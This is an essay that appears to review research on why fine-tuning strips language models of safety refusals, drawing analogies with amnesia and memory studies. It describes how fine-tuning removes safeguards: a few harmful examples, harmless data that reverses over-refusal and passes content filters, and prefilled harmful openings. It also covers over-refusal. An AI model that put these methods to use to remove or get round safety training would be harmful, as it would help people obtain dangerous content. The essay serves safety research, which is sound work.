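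Dienes, Baddeley and Jansari (2012), in *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning*, estimated a higher learning rate in one patient with amnesia than in healthy people. The patient, J.C., had severe amnesia after an aneurysm at 20, with damage confined to the hippocampal area. On 18 days he made 300 guesses about whether a square would appear on the left or the right of a screen. The sequence was random, so the guesses showed only how strongly he was reacting to recent events. His estimated learning rate was 0.80, compared with 0.63 for 50 healthy people.

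At a rate of 0.80, the latest event supplies 80% of the expectation, the one before it 16% and the one before that 3%. At 0.63, the shares are 63%, 23% and 9%, so a higher rate means a shorter memory. Dienes and colleagues suspect that J.C. had trouble adjusting his rate to the task. They do not claim that all amnesic patients learn quickly or that people have only one memory system.

J.C.'s result conflicts with Shanks's account, so learning rate is not yet a good general explanation of amnesia. In a language model, however, the experimenter sets the learning rate, and Joshi and colleagues found that a lower one could greatly reduce forgetting. The same network can lose or keep what it learned depending on the learning rate, without any difference in where the learning is stored.

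### A patient who crosses the line

Lonni Sue Johnson, known to researchers as L.S.J., was a professional illustrator, amateur viola player and pilot until encephalitis in 2007 destroyed her hippocampus on one side and left only 4% of it on the other. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* (Valtonen, Gregory and colleagues, 2014) reports that her intelligence was in the normal range but that she could not remember any event from before her illness, including anything from her ten-year marriage.

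She could still learn music. In two sessions on one day, she practised two of three viola pieces that had been composed for her and matched for difficulty. She improved more on those two than on the third, both immediately and two weeks later, although she did not know she had played them before. Playing a new viola piece is a much more complicated skill than tracing a star, and she learned it with practically no hippocampus.

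She had lost much of her knowledge of facts, even in her own fields, and could not recognise a Van Gogh or name a famous composer. Yet she could explain how to prepare a watercolour palette and how to keep a plane from stalling. Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* describes spoken tests of about 80 questions on each of four skills. She scored nearly as high as experienced people in art and driving, and lower in music and flying, though still far above novices.

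These answers are declarative memory by the usual definition, since she stated them in words, and that knowledge survived along with the skills it served. She may have kept it because she had used it more often than she had thought about painters, but we can't determine this from the tests. She was also impaired at learning which shapes or sounds tend to occur together, which people often do without trying.

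Reber (2013), in *The neural basis of implicit learning and memory*, suggests that the boundary is so irregular because learning without awareness is a general property of the brain's circuits, which improve at whatever they repeatedly do. Nobody has found an injury that removes all such learning but leaves conscious memory intact, although we would expect one if this learning had its own system. On this view, it is a mistake to look for a transformer's counterpart to "the habit system", because people have no single habit system.

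### How fine-tuning differs from brain damage

The location of a brain lesion largely determines what a patient loses. What a model loses to fine-tuning also depends on the new answers it learns to give, a factor with no equivalent in brain damage. Peng and colleagues changed the same VO weights to teach a model the same search in two runs. The old facts mostly disappeared in one run and mostly survived in the other because 1% of the examples were different.

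Practice may also protect what a network has learned from damage but not from further training. Bullinaria found that networks learn frequent and regular items faster, and that these items withstand more damage. But practice did not stop the small network that French describes from forgetting its first sums when it was trained further. The survival of well-practised behaviour after an injury is therefore weak evidence that it will survive more training.

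A transformer's functions are also more entangled than those that amnesia separates. H.M.'s operation left him unable to remember the previous hour but did not harm his intelligence. In the transformer that Peng and colleagues trained, removing any one kind of weight destroyed both its skill and its recall of facts. When that transformer learned something new, its skill was at least as fragile as its facts. Qwen's skills were damaged less, but only when the researchers confined the new learning to the feed-forward weights.

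Calling a model's behaviour a habit requires evidence besides its surviving fine-tuning, such as how slowly the behaviour developed or whether it fails in a new format. Research on amnesia has a similar problem. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* notes that it is circular to classify a task as implicit because amnesic patients can do it.

Even if language models store facts and skills separately, refusal would be hard to classify as either. A model has to recognize that a request is harmful, which depends partly on knowledge, and then decline it. Fine-tuning could weaken the knowledge, the tendency to decline, or the connection between the two, and the attack success rate could rise by the same amount in each case.

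## Why refusals are lost in fine-tuning

Researchers documented the loss of refusals before they had much evidence about its cause. For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use and had GPT-4 rate models' replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful). Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised the share of replies rated 5 from 1.8% to 88.8%. One pass through the harmless Alpaca dataset raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%, and the same dataset raised it from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat.

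One possible cause is catastrophic forgetting. Another is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which training a model to answer ordinary requests may also make it more willing to answer harmful ones. Replaying refusals during fine-tuning only partly prevented the loss. GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave fully harmful replies 22.1% of the time after fine-tuning on Alpaca data mixed with 1,000 refusals of harmful requests.

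### The first few words of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma 7B the same 330 requests. Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

Refusals depend largely on their opening words. The Llama base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that people who open this way don't go on to help, so safety training could succeed just by making the opening more likely.

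The probability of a whole harmful reply h to a request x is a product:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the first token of the reply. If training lowers the probability of that token from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole reply becomes 500 times less likely, even if the model would continue it as readily as before. Standard training does little to teach the model more than this, because people who write example refusals don't begin by helping and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening that the trainers could penalise.

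Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained models with their base models on harmful replies and found that the KL divergence between them was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful continuation 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

Fine-tuning also changed the opening tokens most. In a run on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the first few tokens had the largest gradients and shifts in probability. Qi and colleagues then tried a training objective that limited changes to the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, Llama's attack success rate was 3.2% with this objective and 23.4% with the standard one. The new objective caused almost no loss in summary quality.

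Gemma's results are harder to explain. Nearly all its refusals opened with the same words, yet fine-tuning it on three harmless datasets without any such protection raised its attack success rate from 1.8% to at most 2.9%. A stock opening evidently isn't enough to make refusals vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmless data.

Safety training can also affect later parts of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained Llama on examples in which a harmful reply breaks off and turns into a refusal. When they then started the model's reply with five harmful tokens, it continued harmfully only 2.8% of the time. This model also lost less of its safety behaviour when fine-tuned on harmless data, though harmful data could still remove it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from preference training done in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, this method suppressed unsafe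 text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did, on average across three models. The stronger suppression makes refusals harder to bypass, but it doesn't establish that they will survive further training.

### Refusals as isolated patterns

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, attribute the problem to the refusal as a whole, including how little it relates to the request. They collected replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of replies to ordinary instructions and in more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

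They call such a pattern an outlier mode. The original model would have assigned the replies a low probability, and the replies hardly vary with the request. They hypothesize that training can easily add such a pattern and just as easily overwrite it, because it has few connections to the rest of what the model has learned to say.

To test this, they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a natural safety reply written for each request. The model learned both fixed responses equally fast. Within roughly 100 training steps, it reproduced either one almost perfectly, even for harmful requests it had not seen in training. It never reproduced the natural replies as closely.

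This comparison favours the hypothesis by design, because the researchers scored word overlap. A fixed sentence is the correct answer to every new request, whereas a good natural reply could take many forms. Still, the close match between the fixed refusal and the arbitrary sentence suggests that the model could learn the refusal without learning much about harm.

They also measured how strongly training on each kind of answer would change the weights. Using the same Llama-3-8B model and four harmful requests, they calculated the gradient for the output head, the final set of weights that turns the model's internal state into token probabilities.

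| Answer the model had to learn | Loss | Size of gradient | Similarity to the fixed refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Natural reply to the particular request | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

For a single token, this gradient is

(p − y) hᵀ

where p contains the model's predicted probabilities, y is 1 for the wanted token and 0 for all others, and h is the internal state. The less probable the wanted token, the larger the gap between p and y. If the losses are averages per token, as is usual, the model typically gave each token of the fixed refusal a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 29% for a natural reply. Teaching the fixed refusal therefore required a much larger change.

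The size of a gradient measures how strongly training pushes a model toward an answer, but doesn't directly measure how easily later training will remove that answer. The natural replies were also longer, more varied and more closely tied to the request, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't separate these differences.

### Safety answers that explain the harm

One remedy, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), replaces stock refusals with answers that explain what is wrong with a request and redirect the person. An instruction-tuned model from the same family is prompted to analyse why the request is harmful, then writes the answer. Llama's first attempts opened with a conventional refusal 93.9% of the time, so the researchers weakened that tendency in the Llama and Qwen models that wrote the answers. Afterwards, 0.21% of Llama's answers opened that way,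 and their average length rose from 36 words to 117.

Zhang and colleagues then trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, using fixed refusals, the instruction-tuned model's usual replies, or NEST answers. Afterwards they fine-tuned each model on 10,000 harmless Alpaca examples. A judge model rated replies to a separate set of harmful requests on a five-point scale of harm, and the table gives the share rated 3 or higher. The last column is the share of safe replies after the harmless fine-tuning divided by the share before it.

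| Base model and source of harmful requests | Safety answers | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | Safe replies retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, BeaverTails | Fixed | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35% |
| | Usual | 37.7% | 68.7% | 50% |
| | NEST | 35.1% | 60.6% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do Not Answer | Fixed | 49.3% | 74.8% | 50% |
| | Usual | 46.5% | 63.8% | 68% |
| | NEST | 28.8% | 58.7% | 58% |
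| Mistral-7B, SorryBench | Fixed | 23.9% | 86.5% | 18% |
| | Usual | 18.3% | 73.2% | 33% |
| | NEST | 10.5% | 70.1% | 33% |

NEST produced the safest model at both stages in all three cases, but its Llama model was still unsafe after harmless fine-tuning. It gave harmful replies about 61% of the time, compared with about 80% for fixed refusals.

The table also suggests that explaining the harm accounts for only part of the benefit. In each model, replacing fixed refusals with the instruction-tuned model's usual replies closed more than half of the final gap with NEST. For Qwen, those replies also kept a larger share of their starting level than the NEST answers did, and NEST finished ahead because it had started with a large lead.

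NEST's advantage held for training on school mathematics problems as well as on Alpaca. After the mathematics training, the refusal rate of the Llama model with fixed refusals fell from 60.6% to 16.2%, while with NEST it fell from 67.7% to 34.2%. The NEST model wasn't simply refusing more of everything, since the two models refused harmless but sensitive requests about equally often (9.6% with NEST and 9.2% with fixed refusals). But before any further training, although NEST gave fewer replies with usable harmful detail overall, it gave slightly more when the detail had to meet a stricter threshold for specificity (5.2% against 4.0%).

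The gains were smaller with preference training. DPO cut one Mistral model's rate of harmful replies to 0.06%, but fine-tuning on harmless data raised it to 75.4%. In the version trained with NEST preferences, the rate rose from 0.19% to 71.3%. An almost perfect score right after safety training therefore did not guarantee that the training would last.

A further DPO experiment separates the effects a little better. The researchers had Alpaca-7B write many answers to each request, kept the safe ones, and varied which of them they trained the model to prefer. After harmless fine-tuning, 58.6% of replies were harmful when the model had been trained to prefer the most probable safe answers, compared with 65.8% for the least probable. Before that fine-tuning, the model trained on the least probable answers had been slightly safer. This fits the hypothesis that a behaviour lasts longer when it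 is closer to what the model would have said anyway, though the chosen answers may also have differed in other ways.

### Harmless data that reverses needless refusals

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) followed a small Qwen model as it learned to refuse and found that it began refusing harmless requests early. The model treated harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded harmful as similar, so learning to refuse one kind made it more likely to refuse the other. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the gradients, where training on harmful requests also pushes a model towards refusing some harmless ones.

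Training a model to answer harmless requests that it tends to refuse can also make it more willing to answer harmful ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found this in three models fine-tuned on such harmless requests, paired with ordinary helpful answers. An automatic content filter flagged none of these examples. On a five-point scale of harm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 2.82 after this training, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary harmless data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data.

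The effect occurred only when the training reversed a strong tendency to refuse and the model could not easily tell the training requests from others. In two versions of the experiment, Llama initially refused more than 90% of the training requests. After training, the attack success rate was 5% in the version where a superficial cue marked these requests and 69% in the version without one. The rate was probably low with the cue because the model had learned to disregard it and otherwise refused as before. Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise.

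This is a practical problem for developers who want models to refuse fewer harmless requests. For instance, training a model to stop refusing innocent medical questions could also weaken refusals the developer wants to keep, and checking the training data for harmful content would not reveal the risk.

### What separates the explanations

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorts explanations for lost safety behaviour into those about the model, such as shallow refusals, and those about the fine-tuning data. The best-known explanation of the second type is gradient conflict, in which an update that improves the new answers also makes refusals less likely. Safety offset learning looks like a clear case, because the model has to answer the training requests and refuse harmful ones, even though it treats the two as alike.

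Guo and colleagues tested whether refusals are lost only when the fine-tuning data conflicts with them. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful examples, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that resembled them least. The model complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. With a second ranking method, it complied with 66.7%. Avoiding conflict therefore reduced the loss of refusals but did not come close to preventing it.

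This test may understate the role of conflict, since it measured the gradients only at the start. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), the first updates can be orthogonal to the directions that refusals depend on, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then turns later updates towards them. *RefusalGuard* (2026) observed growing interference with those directions during fine-tuning, but the run used ten harmful examples, so interference would be expected anyway. Guo and colleagues instead favour the explanation that fine-tuning disrupts a late step linking the recognition of harm to the refusal.

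Shallow wording and isolated patterns are harder to tell apart as explanations, because a stock refusal is usually both shallow and isolated. Protecting the first five tokens would help under either explanation. Zhang and colleagues ran a more useful comparison by combining fixed refusals with the deeper training that Qi and colleagues proposed. In Mistral, the deeper training lowered the initial rate of harmful replies from 23.9% to 15.7%, but after harmless fine-tuning the rate was 85.2%, almost the same as without the deeper training. In Llama and Qwen, it made the models much less safe before fine-tuning and slightly less safe after it. Changing what the refusals said helped in all three models, so a refusal's content seems to matter more for retention than how far into a reply its influence reaches.

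The isolated-pattern explanation also has gaps. Zhang and colleagues measured how improbable each set of safety answers was under the original model and compared this with the later rise in harm. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each model, but only 0.28 when they pooled the results. Gemma's stock refusals also survived fine-tuning on harmless data that removed some of Llama 2's.

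The training method can matter as much as the refusals or the data. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples and saw no increase in harm, but Guo and colleagues saw most refusals disappear after training the same model on the same kind of data. The most likely reason is that Wang and colleagues used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA with 100 examples, the model complied with only 2.4% of harmful requests, though this rose to 44.8% with 5,000 examples.

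These explanations are compatible. Zhang and colleagues varied the form of the refusals and kept the later data the same, while Wang and colleagues varied the later data and kept the original refusals the same. Both changes affected how much of the refusal behavior survived. An isolated refusal is probably easy to remove, but whether fine-tuning removes it depends on what the model learns next and how freely the weights can change.

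### Quickly learned and quickly lost

Fixed refusals are learned and lost quickly, which fits the episode hypothesis. A model can learn one in about 100 steps, and Llama lost most of its refusals in 25 updates. E.P. and G.P., by contrast, took many weeks to learn their object habits. But nobody then trained the two men to choose the opposite objects, and such training might have erased their habits too.

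In other respects, a fixed refusal is more like a habit. Llama 2's refusals depended on their usual form, much as E.P.'s sentence completions did, and often failed once a reply had started in the wrong way. A fixed refusal is therefore as fragile as an episodic memory but as rigid as a habit. Neither hypothesis predicts this combination.

Natural safety answers may last longer for the same reason that McRae and Hetherington's pretrained networks forgot so little. These answers use abilities the model already has, such as explaining why a scam hurts people. Learning them therefore requires smaller changes to the weights, and later training on ordinary text is less likely to conflict with them.

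Practice at refusing gave refusals some protection from fine-tuning, as the habit hypothesis predicts, but not much. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Llama on 256 extra safety examples and another on about 10,000. Neither copy then complied with any of the harmful test requests. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised compliance to 85.7% in the first copy and 59.6% in the second. For Qwen, with the same two amounts of safety training, the figures were 72.4% and 67.5%.

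## Whether lost safety behaviour is erased or only inaccessible

A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may have lost what its safety training taught it, or it may still have that learning but not use it. Similarly, neuroscientists have argued for years about whether retrograde amnesia destroys memories or only blocks access to them, as Knight describes in *Researchers find lost memories*.

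### Detecting a memory that a test misses

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then timed how long he took to learn them again. Even when he could no longer recite a list, he might relearn it faster than he had first learned it. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write his measure, savings, as

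Q = (L − L_t) / L

where L is the time taken to learn the list at first and L_t the time taken to relearn it after a delay t. Savings are 0 if relearning takes as long as the first learning and 1 if it takes no time at all. After a day, Ebbinghaus's savings were about 0.34. The method still works: in Murre and Dros (2015), *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, one person spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists, with results similar to his.

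Murre and Chessa show why savings can measure what is left of a memory. If its strength grows in proportion to study time and a fraction f survives the delay, relearning has to supply only the missing part. So L = fL + L_t, where L is the original study time and L_t is the relearning time, and savings equal f. Someone who first needed ten minutes and kept 40% of the strength would need six minutes to relearn. This result assumes steady growth. If strength grows faster at some stages, such as the first few minutes, a large saving in time can reflect a small surviving memory, or the reverse.

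Ebbinghaus also timed himself learning lists he had never read. Six of them took him 1,270 seconds, compared with 454 seconds for six lists he had read 64 times the day before. Without the first figure, he could not have attributed the second to memory, because the lists might simply have been easy.

A more direct method is to reactivate the memory in the brain. In *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia* (2015), Ryan, Roy and colleagues conditioned mice to be afraid and tagged the neurons that were active during learning. They then gave the mice a drug that blocks the protein synthesis needed to consolidate a memory. The mice could not retrieve the memory afterwards, but activating the tagged neurons with light brought it back. The amnesic mice lacked the stronger synapses that usually accompany a consolidated memory. However, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Retrograde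 amnesia* (2015), the tagged cells in the hippocampus were still connected to those in the amygdala.

*Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes an experiment that tested whether light revives memories that mice naturally forget from infancy or only frightens the mice. Some mice received foot shocks at 17 days old, while others spent time in the same place without shocks. At 63 days, the experimenters directed light at the cells they had tagged in infancy. Only the shocked mice froze in fear, although both groups had equal numbers of tagged cells, so the fear must have come from the early shocks.

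Reviving a memory may also strengthen it. *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* reports that mice given light stimulation seemed to recognise a familiar mouse two days later, without further stimulation. The researchers suggest that the stimulation may have acted like a new learning event. Similarly, when a few examples restore a model's refusals, it is hard to tell how much of that behaviour the model had retained and how much it learned from the examples.

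### Inside a model that has stopped refusing

Guo and colleagues, who attribute the loss of refusals to a disrupted step between recognising harm and refusing, also measured what else their models lost. When 100 harmless examples raised compliance to 85.7% in the Llama copy with 256 extra safety examples, its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, which is substantial but much less than its loss of refusals. The difference is clearer in the matching copy of Qwen, which also lost most of its refusals while its MMLU score fell only from 74.0% to 70.9%.

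Those scores mostly reflect knowledge from pretraining, whereas the extra safety training was recent. For a fairer comparison, Guo and colleagues also taught the models science questions or news articles before fine-tuning them on the same 100 examples. Qwen gained 7.3 points on the news test and then lost 1.5 of them. In the other three cases, the extra teaching raised the score by at most two points or lowered it, and the later fine-tuning left the score below where it had started. So only the Qwen news result is good evidence that new knowledge survives when new refusals don't.

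To see what the refusing and non-refusing models computed, Guo and colleagues read out their internal states layer by layer. A model normally turns only its last internal state into scores for the next token, but the same conversion can be applied to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. At the point where the reply begins, they compared the scores of typical refusal words with those of typical compliance words:

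margin = highest refusal score − highest compliance score

In the copy of Llama trained on about 10,000 safety examples, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the refusal score never exceeded it. The tendency to refuse was apparently still present but outweighed.

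This is a correlation, so they also tried activation patching, which copies an internal state from one model into another as both process the same request. They measured how much of the difference between the models each copied state carried over:

effect = (margin after patching − original margin) / (donor's margin − original margin)

The effect was larger at later layers. Copying the refusing model's state after the last layer into the compliant model restored 96.9% of the refusing model's margin for refusal over compliance, and copying in the other direction made the refusing model favour compliance. Guo and colleagues conclude that the last layer controls whether the model refuses or complies.

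That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A state copied after the last layer contains the results of every earlier layer, and the model only has to convert it into token scores. Copying it should therefore transfer nearly the whole difference between the two models, no matter which layers fine-tuning changed. The weaker effect of patching earlier layers is more informative, because it suggests that the later layers of the fine-tuned model can override a state that would have led to refusal in the original.

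A separate measurement also points to the last layer. Guo and colleagues used Fisher information to estimate how strongly a small change to each set of weights could affect refusals. For the last weight matrix in the final feed-forward block, this sensitivity rose by a factor of 11.2 after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2 for answers to science questions. They take the increase to mean that fine-tuning made the path to refusal fragile.

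The difference between the two figures could also be a result of the loss of refusals. The estimate uses the gradient for producing a refusal, which tends to grow as refusals become less probable. The model still answered most science questions correctly, so the gradient for producing those answers would be expected to grow less. The two figures show where the model would now have to change to refuse again, but they don't establish why it stopped refusing.

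In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) shifted the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct in various directions, before and after fine-tuning, and mapped how the loss changed. The map for harmful content differed by 1.46% between the two models, and the map for general instructions by 20.37%. The researchers infer that fine-tuning moved safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model rather than erasing it. But the loss measures how well a model predicts a text, so the similar maps for harmful content suggest only that the model still processes it in much the same way, which it could do without retaining any tendency to refuse.

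### How few examples bring refusals back

Ten safety examples were enough to return compliance to 0% in the models that Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples had the same effect.

For a model, we can define savings by counting examples instead of seconds:

savings = 1 − (examples needed to relearn) / (examples needed to learn at first)

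With 50 examples for relearning and 10,000 for the original safety training, savings are 1 − 50/10,000, or 99.5%. This figure overstates the evidence that the refusals were still stored, because the model didn't need all 10,000 examples. The copy trained on 256 also reached 0%. Replacing 10,000 with 256 gives savings of 80.5%, and even fewer examples might have been enough.

The savings also depend on whether training is counted in examples or weight updates. Guo and colleagues trained on the 256 examples in batches of 20 for five passes, or 65 updates. If they used their listed recovery settings, batches of eight for five passes, the 50 recovery examples took 35 updates, and the savings fall to 46%. These figures don't compare relearning with learning for the first time, because both copies began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the requests.

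A single example can be enough to restore lost safety behaviour. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on harmful answers, then trained them for ten passes on one refusal to help bypass security checks. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | Then one safety example | After 1,000 harmful examples | Then one safety example |
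|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 10.6% |

An algorithm had picked this example from 256 candidates, but the choice was not critical. Of the refusals from different categories tested on Llama 2, the least effective, about malicious software, still cut the rate from 95.2% to 16.4%. Recovery also worked when the harmful training data had included the same question with a harmful answer. The models kept their scores on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for, such as writing database queries, so they had not started refusing everything.

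One example probably works so well because refusals are nearly interchangeable as training signals. Training on a single general refusal pushed the weights in directions that overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 with those from all 256 examples, where 1 would be complete overlap. Moving a damaged model's weights along just 20 such directions restored its refusals.

A model could quickly recover its tendency to refuse without any stored memory of the original training. If training on any refusal changes the weights in much the same way, a single example might teach a model to refuse whether or not it had ever refused before.

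The recovered models also refused more than the originals had. Mistral answered 23.6% of the harmful requests before any of this training and 16.4% at the end. If the single example had only uncovered the old behaviour, the rate should have returned to roughly 23.6%. At least part of the refusal therefore seems to be new.

### The missing comparison

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that models learn a fixed refusal as quickly as any arbitrary sentence, so a model that has lost one will relearn it easily even if nothing of it remains.

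Researchers could answer the objection by adding a never-aligned model as a control, like the mice that had never received shocks. They could make one by teaching a base model to follow instructions using data without refusals, then train it and the fine-tuned model on the same ten safety examples with the same settings. If both stopped complying with harmful requests, fast recovery would be no evidence of storage. If only the fine-tuned model did, the original safety training must have left something behind.

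Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhang, He and colleagues report such a control. Their results are still useful in practice, since a developer who wants refusals back may not care where they come from. But the missing control is a serious problem when asking whether the original learning survived.

Guo and colleagues started the fine-tuned models' replies with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. Compliance fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the copy trained on 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy trained on about 10,000. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge of safety, so the knowledge must still have been there. But a similar phrase also worked on the Llama base model that Qi, Panda and colleagues tested, which serves as a rough control because it had never had safety training. The recovery is therefore weak evidence that later safety training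 survived.

A never-aligned model would have learned something about refusing, since pretraining text contains refusals. It can still serve as a control for finding out what safety training added, because whatever pretraining taught would be present in both models.

The problem is easier to solve for facts. Machine unlearning tries to remove particular information from a model, ideally so that it behaves as if it had been retrained without that information. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied a Llama 2 model that knew about 200 invented authors. They made the model unlearn ten of the authors until it no longer produced their names, then fine-tuned it on questions asking for the names of other authors. The missing names came back, although the new data did not contain them.

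A model that produces one invented author's name after relearning another's must have stored it all along, because nobody could work out one name from the other. Recovered refusals are weaker evidence of storage. "I can't help with that" is the right answer to many requests, so a model that learns to say it for one can say it for the others, even if it hadn't stored the behaviour.

The form of the new questions mattered more than their subject. With one unlearning method, training on questions about the same ten authors' birthplaces or occupations did not bring back any names, but training on questions worded like the unlearned ones, about different authors, brought names back within a few updates. The information became accessible again once training had restored the right kind of question and answer, much as E.P. and G.P. could use what they had learned about objects only when they saw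 the objects in pairs.

Researchers could also test refusals using content the model can't guess. They might teach a model to refuse questions about 50 arbitrarily chosen invented companies and to answer questions about 50 others. After removing the refusals by fine-tuning, they would retrain the model to refuse questions about half of the forbidden companies. If it then began refusing questions about the other half, while still answering questions about the permitted companies, it must have retained information about which companies were forbidden.

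### Facts that disappear and return

Spurious forgetting, in which learning is still stored but inaccessible, sometimes reverses without any reminder. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) produced a clear case in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. They used invented biographies, so they knew exactly what a model had learned and when.

Researchers trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They randomly split the possible values of these attributes into two halves, and gave people in group A values only from the first half and people in group B values only from the second. After the model had learned both groups' attributes, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose values all came from group B's half.

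The model's recall of group A fell from almost perfect to 12%, well before it had learned the new facts. As training on the new people continued, much of the lost recall came back, although nobody from group A reappeared in the data. Recall then declined again, slowly and permanently.

When the new people's answers came from both halves, there was a slow decline instead of a collapse and return. The amount of new training was the same, so the pattern depended on what the new answers had in common.

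Even at the lowest point, the model had kept most of what it knew about group A. Among the answers in the correct half, the right one still ranked first for 86% of the facts. Suppose the model scores the correct city 5, the best wrong city in the same half 2, and the best city in the other half 3. If fine-tuning adds 4 to every city in the other half, the best city there beats the correct one 7 to 5. But the correct city still leads its own half, and subtracting the 4 would make it the answer again.

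The shift affects all the old facts together because the model processes similar questions in similar ways. Questions about birthplaces use the same few sentence patterns, whoever they are about. In a simplified model, Palit and colleagues derive the early movement of an old fact's internal state h:

dh/dt ≈ −α δ̄

Here α is how much the questions have in common, and δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. Early on, all the new facts push towards the same half of the answers, so their errors add up. If the answers came from both halves, the errors would largely cancel. Each old fact also drifts by a small amount that depends on how it happens to overlap with particular new facts.

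The recovery comes from normalisation, a step in which the network rescales each internal state to a fixed length. Suppose a state contains one unit of information about a particular person and three units of the common shift. After rescaling to length 1, the personal part measures 1/√10, or about 0.32. This reduction does no harm while the model is only learning which half the new answers belong to. But picking the right city for each new person depends on the personal part, so training shrinks the shift. The old facts then become readable again. Nothing reverses the old facts' individual drifts, which accumulate and cause the final decline.

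To test this explanation, Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part of the change from the transformer's answer scores. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. This is better evidence than fast relearning, because the subtraction taught the model nothing about group A.

They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts and tested its recall of 422 facts from pretraining. When the new facts were about invented people, recall fell from 87% to 28% after 80 steps, then rose to 38% after 400. When they were about real products and their manufacturers, recall fell to 73% and then to 55%, and never recovered. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product gives a clue to its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker, so the common shift keeps helping the model with the new facts and training does not reverse it. The two kinds of new facts also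 differed in other ways, so this explanation is less certain than the one for the small transformer.

In both cases, most of the lost facts were still stored in the model. Removing the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix raised recall after 80 steps from 28% to 77% for the invented people, and from 73% to 88% for the products. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect on recall.

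Lost refusals could work in a similar way. Ordinary instruction data pairs almost every request with a helpful reply, which might push the model towards helpful openings for all requests, including harmful ones. That would fit Guo and colleagues' layer-by-layer scores, in which refusal still rose but compliance rose higher. Helpful openings stay useful throughout training, so on this account refusals should not return by themselves.

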